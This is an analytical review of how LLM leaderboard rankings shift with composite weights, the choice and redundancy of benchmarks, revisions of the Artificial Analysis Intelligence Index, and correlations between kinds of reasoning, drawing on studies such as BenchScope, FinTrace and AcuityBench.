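| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

Every model got full marks for continuity, so it has no effect on the order. On both of the other components, the top four models are in the same order, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus down to Qwen, and Muse Spark is last. Those five places would therefore be the same under any weights, not just the three sets that Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried. Only the order of Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the weights, because Gemini scores higher on business and GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on the other component. With continuity fixed at 10%,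 Gemini stays ahead only if business counts for more than about 59%.

The comparison with people is more fragile. Human experts who ran the same shop averaged 0.708, just above DeepSeek's 0.700. They were much more reliable (0.944) but made slightly less money (0.599). DeepSeek would be ahead if business counted for more than about 77% of the composite instead of 70%. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also report that the human score falls to 0.656 when they count only each scenario's earliest completed attempt.

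The order also held in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), but for a different reason. This benchmark has AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. Finishing the experiment counts for 15% of the score, accuracy for 35%, and showing behaviour patterns typical of people for 50%. Four inexpensive models did each experiment ten times, and their order was the same under these weights and three other sets, one of which counted only the behaviour patterns. At the original weights, the models scored 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4 points, and gaps of eight points or more are hard to close by changing the weights a little.

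The choice of sessions changed the order. Alibaba's Qwen3 model often stopped early, and only 41 of its 100 sessions produced enough data to measure its behaviour. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions with enough data for each model, Qwen rose from 26.4 points to 48.3 and from fourth place to third. The second, third and fourth models were then within about five points of one another, and the weights began to affect their order. Counting only the behavioural patterns moved Qwen up to second.

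In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on how well they use data tools to answer financial questions. The overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics, such as choosing the right tools, avoiding duplicate requests and giving a correct final answer. They left out each metric in turn, reweighted the groups of metrics in two ways, and replaced the mean with the median. The same three models always ranked highest, and Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings never fell below 0.974.

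With 13 models, a tau of 0.974 means that one of the 78 pairs flipped, so none of these changes flipped more than one pair. In the rebalanced versions, the pair that flipped was Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose original scores were 0.589 and 0.585. Changing the grader had a larger effect. An AI model scored six of the nine metrics, and when Cao and colleagues replaced it with another model, two pairs flipped, including the models in second and third place.

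However, these changes were moderate, and none gave any metric more than 16.7% of the total weight. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.788 and GPT-5.4 third with 0.737, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on factually correct final answers, 3.00 out of 5 against 2.65. If that metric counted for about 48% of the total and the other eight shared the rest equally, GPT-5.4 would tie with Opus. That is much more than its original weight of one ninth, but a client who mainly wants the right answer might choose it.

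Testing different weights is more informative when the weights cover a wider range. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write the code that records what a program is doing, the same two models came first and second under every weighting tested, but all of these weightings kept the components in their original order of importance. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models set questions for one another, tested five weightings, from counting only a model's answers to counting only its questions. GPT-5.5 was first under all five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview was second when only answers counted, but fifth when questions made up a quarter of the score.

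### Close fields

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a patient needs care, on four levels from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Of the 527 clear cases in the main accuracy score, 262 are emergencies, so that level counts for about half of the score, though nobody chose that weight.

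Claude Opus 4.7 was still first and Llama 3.3 70B still last when Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels equal weight. Tau between the new and original rankings was 0.818, which means that six of the 66 pairs among the 12 models switched order. At least one model moved three places.

Different weights could have changed the order of the models in second to sixth place, because their accuracies were close (79.3% to 76.1%) and they made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in second place, recognized 260 of the 262 emergencies, but it rated 18% of all cases as more urgent than they were. GPT-5-mini, in third, did that in only 5.5% of cases, but it rated 16.5% as less urgent than they were, compared with 2.5% for Gemini. Giving emergencies less weight would reduce Gemini's advantage. Opus's first place was not affected because it was six points ahead of Gemini.

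The original weighting follows the mix of cases in the collection, which, as Linzmayer and colleagues point out, isn't the mix that a deployed system would see. Equal weighting treats a missed emergency as no worse than sending somebody with a cold to a doctor. A hospital would probably want to set its own weights based on how much harm each mistake does.

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far eight models shift from reporting other people's views to giving their own when a prompt invites them to. The top three models had composite scores of 0.805, 0.782 and 0.781, with overlapping margins of error, and the fourth had 0.690. Equal weights and several other combinations kept DeepSeek-V3.2 first and the same four models on top. But Gemma 3 27B was first on the component with the largest weight, the share of sentences that express the model's own view. The paper treats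 the top four as a reliable group and does not name a winner among the first three.

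## How much does the order depend on which benchmarks are included?

Adding or removing a benchmark usually leaves most of a leaderboard's order intact, but it can easily change which model comes first. The largest test of this is *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which covers 4,576 models scored on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2. When Sha and Zhao removed a benchmark that nearly duplicated another, the leading model fell to fourth place.

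Removing a benchmark is the same as setting its weight to zero and sharing that weight among the others. Cao and colleagues removed each of FinTrace's nine metrics in turn, and no removal reversed the order of more than one pair of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard has fewer components and about 350 times as many models, so removing a component could change the order more.

### Six benchmarks, about two signals

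| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a required length or format |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 24 varied reasoning tasks |
| MATH | Competition mathematics |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story, such as a murder mystery |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects |

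The six benchmarks look quite different, but their scores mostly rise and fall together. Sha and Zhao used a statistic called effective dimensionality (ED) to measure how much separate information the benchmarks contain.

The calculation starts with a table that has one row per benchmark and one column per model. Subtracting each row's mean removes the difference between easy and hard benchmarks and leaves the differences between models. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the table into independent patterns. One pattern might be that some models are better at everything. Another might be that some models follow instructions well but are weak at mathematics. Each pattern $i$ has a strength $\sigma_i$, and its square is the amount of variation that the pattern accounts for. Dividing that square by the total for all the patterns gives the pattern's share of the variation,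 $\lambda_i$. With $n$ patterns, the formula is

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

If one pattern accounts for everything, ED is 1. If six patterns account for a sixth each, ED is 6.

For two benchmarks whose scores have the same spread and a correlation of $r$, the two shares are $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$, and the formula reduces to $2/(1+r^2)$. ED is 2 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1.6 when their correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.96, the shares are 98% and 2%, and ED is 1.04, so the second benchmark adds almost no new information.

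On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the strongest pattern accounts for 75.6% of the variation, so ED can be at most $1/0.756^2$, or 1.75. The full calculation gives 1.66, which Sha and Zhao round to 1.7, out of a possible 6.

These results do not show that language models have only one or two abilities. ED depends on the models as well as the benchmarks, and it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of the leaderboard. The 4,576 models also differ greatly in size, and larger models generally do better on everything, which would strengthen the main pattern. Two benchmarks may test different skills that happen to improve together in current models. Sha and Zhao therefore treat ED as a quick check for redundancy and warn against reading it as a count of skills.

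### Counting the same thing twice

BBH and MMLU-Pro are the clearest example of overlap. Spearman's rho between them is 0.96, and it was at least 0.88 in all seven subgroups. An equal-weight composite gives each benchmark a weight of one sixth, so a third of the total goes to what is nearly a single signal. IFEval, which correlates least with the other benchmarks, has half the weight of the pair. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, so the other five scores still overlap heavily, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30.

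This is hard to predict from the benchmarks' descriptions, because one is a collection of reasoning puzzles and the other is a test of academic knowledge. Differently labeled parts of a single benchmark can also give closely correlated results. The average correlation between MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects is 0.95, and between mathematics and physics it is 0.99. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they form only seven groups. Three of the categories test the same simple skill in Python, Java and JavaScript.

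Averaging category scores limits the influence of near-duplicate benchmarks only when the duplicates are in the same category. If a leaderboard put BBH under "reasoning" and MMLU-Pro under "knowledge", it would still count nearly the same signal twice.

Adding a benchmark can make a collection less varied. Sha and Zhao found that adding a BBH sub-task to the leaderboard as a separate entry raised ED by 24%, while adding a MATH sub-task lowered it by 28%. They recommend adding a new benchmark only if its rho with every existing one is below 0.7.

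### Removing benchmarks

The table below compares the six-benchmark order with the order from smaller sets. Without ties, the share of pairs that flip is $(1-\tau)/2$.

| Benchmarks used | Kendall's tau with the full order | Pairs of models that flip |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| Best set of four: IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro | 0.943 | 2.9% |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR only | 0.837 | 8.2% |
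| All except IFEval | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Worst set of four | 0.764 | 11.8% |

With MMLU-Pro removed, nine of the ten best models stayed in the top ten, but a version of Qwen2.5-72B took first place. Further down, 1,477 models, about a third of the total, moved by more than 100 places. Because the list is so long, a high tau still leaves room for large moves; 2.7% of the pairs is about 283,000.

MMLU-Pro can affect the ranking even with a rho of 0.96. By the formula for rho, a model's places on the two benchmarks typically differ by about 370 in a list of 4,576. Removing MMLU-Pro also cuts the pair's combined weight from a third to a fifth, which hurts any model that did especially well on both. Sha and Zhao suggest that when two benchmarks correlate above 0.9, a leaderboard can drop one without losing information. That advice works better for preserving the overall order than for deciding first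 place.

Which benchmarks are included matters more than how many. Dropping both GPQA and MuSR, which leaves the best set of four, changes the order about as much as dropping MMLU-Pro alone. Dropping only IFEval changes the order as much as keeping only IFEval, MATH and MuSR. Sha and Zhao chose those three because they overlap least, but only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

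However, a high tau shows only that a smaller set reproduces the six-benchmark order, not that the order is good. The best set of four includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, probably because the full order also counts both. A set with less double counting would have a lower tau even if it were fairer.

The choice of tasks also matters within a single benchmark. Sha and Zhao analysed the results of 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In 32% of pairs of agents, the one ranked lower overall did better in at least one area. For example, the agent ranked second overall solved 54.5% of the problems from Astropy, an astronomy library, while the agent ranked third solved 77.3%.

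Some benchmarks can lose most of their tasks without much change to the order of models. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 8% of the tasks are enough to produce a ranking that has a tau of 0.95 with the full ranking. BigCodeBench, which tests practical programming, needs 56% because its tasks separate models in more varied ways.

### Random weights

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. In the main version, every possible set of weights was equally likely, and the leader changed in 38% of the draws. Altogether, 23 models reached first place.

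They repeated the test with more equal and less equal weights by changing a parameter, alpha. The middle column is the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 16.7%.

| Alpha | Typical variation in a weight | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 (all sets equally likely) | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

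That is close to the University of Hong Kong result, where the leading model loses first place under a third of the possible weights for basic logic, though only two other models ever replace it.

The model that ranked first overall under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. That was still in the top tenth, but someone who needed a model for mathematics would have had little reason to choose it. In a selected group of 188 models, those that ranked higher on MATH tended to rank lower on MuSR, which limits how well any composite can represent both.

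First place may be less stable than the rest of the order partly because the best models differ more in their strengths, so the choice of benchmarks has more effect on which one ranks first. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by composite score and calculated ED for groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the top models prioritized different abilities in training, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions.

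Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. The two effects aren't quite comparable, because they report tau for the sets of benchmarks and changes of leader for the weights. Extreme weights, which changed the leader most often, also come close to removing a benchmark.

### Copied benchmarks

Lin and Lin avoid double counting by giving similar benchmarks less weight, rather than dropping near-duplicates. They tested this on WildScores, a collection of 5,371 scores published by developers for 354 model configurations (counting the same model at different settings separately) on 148 benchmarks. The collection has scores for only about 10% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark.

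A computer program turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. The similarity $k_{ij}$ between two benchmarks is 1 if their descriptions match exactly and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Before rescaling, the weight of benchmark $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k_{ij}}$$

A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. A benchmark with no similarity to the others has a weight of 1. If a leaderboard lists it five times, each copy has a weight of one fifth, so the five together still count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 to each other and none to the rest have a weight of two thirds each, or 1.33 together.

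To test the method, Lin and Lin chose eight benchmarks. For each one, they added four exact copies to the collection, recalculated the ranking and measured how many places the models moved. The copies contain no new information, so ideally no model would move.

| Method | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging of standardized scores | 5.91 places |
| Fitted curves, with equal weights | 1.95 places |
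| Fitted curves, with Lin and Lin's weights | 0.63 places |

The fitted curves are similar to those Ho and colleagues use to estimate a model's ability. Plain averaging does badly partly because the collection is missing so many scores. A typical configuration has about 15 scores. If one of them is for the copied benchmark, copying raises that benchmark's share of the average from 1 in 15 (7%) to 5 in 19 (26%).

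Even with the new weights, one model moved 44 places. Adding copies slightly changes the weights of other benchmarks with similar descriptions, and it changes the starting point of the fit. When Lin and Lin reworded the copies' descriptions, the average movement rose to 0.96 places.

The advantage disappears when few of the models with a score on the original also have scores on the copies, as the next table shows.

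| Models that also have the copied scores | Equal weights | Lin and Lin's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

This happens because, with five listings, each has a weight of one fifth. A model with all five scores gets the full weight for that benchmark, but a model with only the original score gets a fifth of it. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has scores. Average movement at 25% then fell to 0.15 places.

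Exact copies are the easiest case for the method, as Lin and Lin acknowledge. Real benchmarks that overlap have different questions, and the weights depend on descriptions, not on whether the benchmarks rank models alike. The method would probably do little to correct for the overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro, whose descriptions differ but whose scores nearly match. Lin and Lin also didn't check whether the benchmarks that lost the most weight were redundant. The scores also come from developers, who choose which results to publish.

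The new weights made rankings more stable but no better at predicting results on other benchmarks. Including more benchmarks did improve the predictions. Lin and Lin held back some benchmarks and predicted the order of models on them, first from ten benchmarks in an older Artificial Analysis index and then from the whole collection. The average rho rose from 0.804 to 0.839 with their weights and to 0.840 with equal weights. In a separate comparison that left out 38 benchmarks with inconsistent test settings, the gain was 0.024 and no longer statistically significant.

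### Six revisions of one index

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index repeatedly in 2026, so models often have scores from both before and after a change of benchmarks. Some revisions changed the top of the ranking, but the previous leader never fell far behind.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed | Effect at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Pro went from joint first to third |
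| 4.1 (June) | New versions of three benchmarks | IFBench | Same top two among available models |
| 4.1.1 (August) | New graders, one task update | None | Same leader |
| 4.2 (4 September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra pulled ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.3 (7 September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Claude Fable 5.1 went from first to joint first |
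| 5.0 (October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, three upgrades | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | Same leader, new second place |

In January, Artificial Analysis replaced the tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming in its Intelligence Index. The best models had largely mastered them, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. On AIME 2025, the mathematics test, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7%. The new benchmarks tested models on producing office documents, recalling facts without making them up, and research-level physics. Under version 3.0, Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied at 73, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. Under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 was first with 50, Opus second with 49 and Gemini third with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

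In its June revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its tests of office work, command-line work and customer support, which together made up half of version 4.1. The earlier scores below for individual models come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which listed them nine days before the change.

| Model | 7 June | 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | -5.4 |
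| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | -5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | -11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | -10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | -11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | -7.5 |

Every score fell because the tests were harder, but some fell twice as far as others. The top four kept their order. DeepSeek overtook MiMo and caught up with MiniMax. (Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, led both versions but was unavailable when version 4.1 launched.)

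An update in August had much less effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the benchmarks and updated the customer-support tasks. Most scores moved by less than a point, and Claude Opus 5 stayed first with a score of 63. The largest change was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

GPT-6 Astra gained the most from the September revisions. When OpenAI released it, Artificial Analysis described its index performance as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's, in a passage that OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced. In version 4.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol but behind Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.3, released three days later, put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable at 53, although neither Astra nor Sol had changed. One reason for Astra's wider lead over Sol was the harder Terminal-Bench,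 on which Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, that difference is worth 1.9 index points.

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points when version 5 launched, and it had the same rank and score under version 4.3, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows. Second place went from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had 56 points in late September according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), to Astra in version 5. Astra led both science benchmarks, which make up a quarter of the new index.

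These revisions are weaker evidence than a controlled removal test, because Artificial Analysis often changed the benchmarks, their versions and their weights together. The best models also had nearly the same scores on several of the benchmarks it dropped, so removing those could hardly change the order at the top.

Version 5 had its largest effect below the top. In version 4.3, the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis put the new best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind, though its weights were still unreleased. Kimi trailed Opus by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Given their weights in the overall score, those two benchmarks account for about 7 of the 12 points.

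## Do models that reason well on one kind of task reason well on the others?

Across a wide range of models, those that do well on one kind of reasoning usually do well on others, but this pattern can vanish or reverse among the leading models. In the University of Hong Kong test, Spearman's rho between basic logic and contextual reasoning is 0.64 over all 36 models, but -0.68 among the eleven with the highest composite scores.

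### Basic logic and the contextual sub-tasks

Both figures are calculated from HKU's published scores, with tied models each given the average of their ranks. Because there are ties, rho is calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The shortcut formula based on squared differences is exact only without ties, and would give -0.62 for the eleven leading models.

The four contextual sub-tasks differ a lot in how closely they follow basic logic:

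| Contextual sub-task | Rho with basic logic, 36 models |
|---|---|
| Discipline-based reasoning | 0.65 |
| Decision-making under uncertainty | 0.35 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.34 |
| Common sense | 0.28 |

Two unrelated scores for 36 models would give a rho beyond ±0.33 about one time in twenty. The result for common sense could be chance, and the results for decisions and moral reasoning are only just past that threshold. Most of the agreement between the two categories comes from discipline-based reasoning, whose sample question was the geometry problem about a line and a circle. Models that did well on logic puzzles also tended to do well on school mathematics, but their puzzle scores were a poor predictor of how well they planned a vaccine campaign.

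The true correlations between tasks may be stronger than these figures, because most common-sense scores are so close together that a one-point difference can move a model many places in the ranking. Any randomness in the students' marks for open-ended answers also lowers the correlation.

### Why the leaders look like opposites

The eleven leading models all have composites of 88 or more. The table shows four of them and two that missed the cut.

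| Model | Basic logic | Contextual | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97 | 85 | 91 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 96 | 85 | 90.5 |
| Grok 3 (Thinking) | 86 | 90 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 85 | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 |

Among models selected for a high composite score, basic logic and contextual reasoning seem to be opposed, because a model that is weak on one gets in only if it is strong on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 in basic logic, so it needed 92 in contextual reasoning to reach the cutoff of 88, and it scored exactly 92. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 matched o3 in contextual reasoning but missed the cutoff because they scored lower in logic.

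A little algebra shows how this works. If two scores have the same spread and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their sum, $V_s$, is proportional to $1+r$, and the variance of their difference, $V_d$, is proportional to $1-r$. This gives

$$r = \frac{V_s - V_d}{V_s + V_d}$$

With a correlation of 0.64, the variance of the sum, $V_s$, is about 4.6 times the variance of the difference, $V_d$. Selecting the models with the highest sums makes $V_s$ much smaller but leaves $V_d$ roughly unchanged. If $V_s$ falls below $V_d$, the correlation among the selected models becomes negative. The composite scores of the eleven leaders span only 5 points, while the difference between their logic and context scores ranges from 12 points in favour of logic (o3) to 8 in favour of context (Flash).

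Other ways of choosing a group give different results:

| Group of models | Rho between basic logic and contextual reasoning |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.64 |
| The 25 with the lowest composites | 0.39 |
| The ten best in basic logic | -0.24 |
| The eleven best in contextual reasoning | 0.04 |
| The eleven with the highest composites | -0.68 |

Every smaller group shows less agreement than the full list because its models are more alike. The result is strongly negative only when the models are chosen by the sum.

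But selection probably doesn't account for all of it. If the two scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.64, keeping the top 31% by sum would cut $V_s$ to about 27% of its original value and leave a correlation of about 0.1. The actual correlation is far lower. Some of the difference may be real specialisation among the top models, though eleven models are too few to be sure. That would fit Sha and Zhao's finding that scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard contain more separate information among the strongest models than among those just below them.

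### Mathematics and murder mysteries

The Open LLM Leaderboard has a similar reversal. Its closest equivalents to formal and contextual reasoning are MATH and the story-based MuSR. Sha and Zhao found a rho of about 0.5 between the two across all 4,576 models. Among the 188 models with public scores for every sub-task, a group that over-represents well-known models, rho was -0.64 (95% interval -0.71 to -0.54). Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated in this group, while all 15 were positively correlated in the full population.

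Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to model size, measured in parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. Larger models tend to be better at both mathematics and stories, so a list that runs from very small to very large models shows a positive correlation. The selected group covers a narrower range of sizes, with 161 of its 188 models above about 14 billion parameters. A trend that reverses when the data are split into groups is called Simpson's paradox.

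Sha and Zhao's figures show that model size can't fully explain why the correlation between MATH and MuSR differs between the full population and the selected group. After they adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full population (using the 3,502 models of known size) and -0.63 in the selected group. If size were the only cause, these two figures should be close. MATH and MuSR were also positively correlated in each of the seven subgroups of the full leaderboard that they checked, some of which were size bands. Sha and Zhao suggest that the way the 188 models were selected, or differences in how developers trained them, also contributed.

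Within the selected group, the correlation between the two scores was -0.68 for models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and -0.30 for larger ones. Sha and Zhao therefore advise people choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect that those with a higher score on one measure will tend to have a lower score on the other. This advice is sound for well-known models, but the full leaderboard doesn't support it as a general rule.

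*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the training explanation. It analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and separated each benchmark's scores into general ability and a part specific to that benchmark. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a higher MATH-specific score and a lower MuSR-specific one. For models without any such tuning, the pattern was reversed. Mathematics and stories could therefore appear as opposites in a group that mixes tuned and untuned versions of famous models, even if no model had to trade one for the other. The estimate for instruction tuning and MuSR was less reliable than the one for MATH (0.47 against 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1).

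### How well one score can follow two tasks

If two scores are weakly or negatively correlated, no composite can rank models well on both. Sha and Zhao prove an exact limit. For two standardized scores with correlation $\rho$, any composite with positive weights has a correlation with at least one of them no higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

A geometric argument gives the same result. Each score can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, so that the correlation between any two scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two original scores, so $\cos\theta = \rho$. The composite points somewhere between them, and its angles to the two scores add up to $\theta$, so the larger angle is at least $\theta/2$. The best compromise therefore points exactly halfway, which means equal weights. Its correlation with each score is $\cos(\theta/2)$, which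 equals the formula above.

| Pair of scores | Correlation | Angle | Best possible correlation with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 16° | 0.99 |
| Basic logic and contextual reasoning, all 36 models | 0.64 | 50° | 0.91 |
| MATH and MuSR, the selected 188 | -0.64 | 130° | 0.42 |

Combining BBH and MMLU-Pro into a single score loses almost no information about how models differ on each. MATH and MuSR have a correlation of only 0.42, so models' scores on one account for just 18% of the variation in their scores on the other.

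These values are approximate because the proof applies to ordinary correlations between scores, while the table uses rank correlations. The ordinary correlation between the two Hong Kong categories is 0.54, which lowers the limit to 0.88. The lab's composite correlates at 0.91 with basic logic and 0.85 with contextual reasoning. This is close to the best compromise, but the composite correlates more strongly with logic, where scores vary more.

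Among the eleven leading models, the composite score correlates at 0.85 with basic logic but at -0.23 with contextual reasoning, so models that ranked higher overall tended to do slightly worse on it. Someone choosing among these models for everyday judgement would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

### Evidence for a general ability

Many studies have found that benchmark scores rise and fall together. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected official results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 52 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into seven types. When a model improved on one benchmark, it generally improved on others of the same type. This finding comes from reading charts, and the paper reports no correlation coefficients. The paper also can't show whether models that are good at formal logic are good at common sense, because it puts both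 in one category, "commonsense and logical reasoning".

In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that much of what a benchmark measures isn't specific to its subject. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years, since a 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank in the same order on almost any test.

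Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in many scores a single underlying quantity could explain. Psychologists developed the method for human intelligence tests, where the main factor, called g, typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. The main factor in language models' scores often explains more. Ilić and Gignac (2023) estimated 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, but a single factor fitted their data poorly and they needed a second, narrower one. Krakauer (2026) reports 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for data from Artificial Analysis.

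| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |

The share, like the Hong Kong correlation, depends on which models a study includes. When Krakauer removed the tendency of later models to score higher, the share fell from 90% to 77%. On four benchmarks, it was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer treats this drop as tentative because the later group has only four models.

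### What the common factor might be

A strong common factor may reflect something other than reasoning ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results is mostly a proxy for model size. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rises steeply and consistently with the number of parameters, while the parts specific to BBH, GPQA and MuSR hardly change with it.

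Benchmarks may also correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this explanation for human test scores in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, and their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6, even if there is no general ability.

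Real benchmarks seem to mix skills. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled the small set of parameters in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for each of ten abilities and measured how far the model's benchmark scores fell. LogiQA, which is presented as a test of logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and on common sense, and only moderately on deduction. A correlation between a "logic" benchmark and a "common sense" benchmark may therefore exist partly because both test common sense.

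Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

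In the deep world, a strong model should do well on a new kind of task immediately, while in the contingent world it might do badly until its developer trained for it. Deveci and Ataman report that models often do worse on a new, harder benchmark, even in a domain where they had been doing well. That fits the contingent world, but Deveci and Ataman point out that the new questions may simply be more difficult, or that models may have seen the old ones in training.

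### Evidence for specialisation

When Epoch AI analysed the benchmarks behind its capabilities index, the main factor explained about half of the variation in scores. The next pattern, which was only borderline significant, separated models that did well at operating software but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. It sees this as modest evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and software tasks and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

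Krakauer's evidence for specialisation needs careful interpretation. After he removed the common factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, with an average of -0.24. But removing a factor that all five benchmarks share almost equally is close to subtracting each model's average score. Each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal spreads, the average correlation between the leftovers must be exactly -0.25. The arithmetic would therefore produce a negative average like Krakauer's even if the models had no real specialities.

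After adjusting for overall performance, scores on MATH and the science benchmark GPQA were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and HumanEval, which tests coding (0.53). But GSM8K and GPQA had a correlation of -0.80. Models that were unusually good at hard, multi-step problems for their overall level tended to be unusually weak at routine ones, though this is based on only 19 models.

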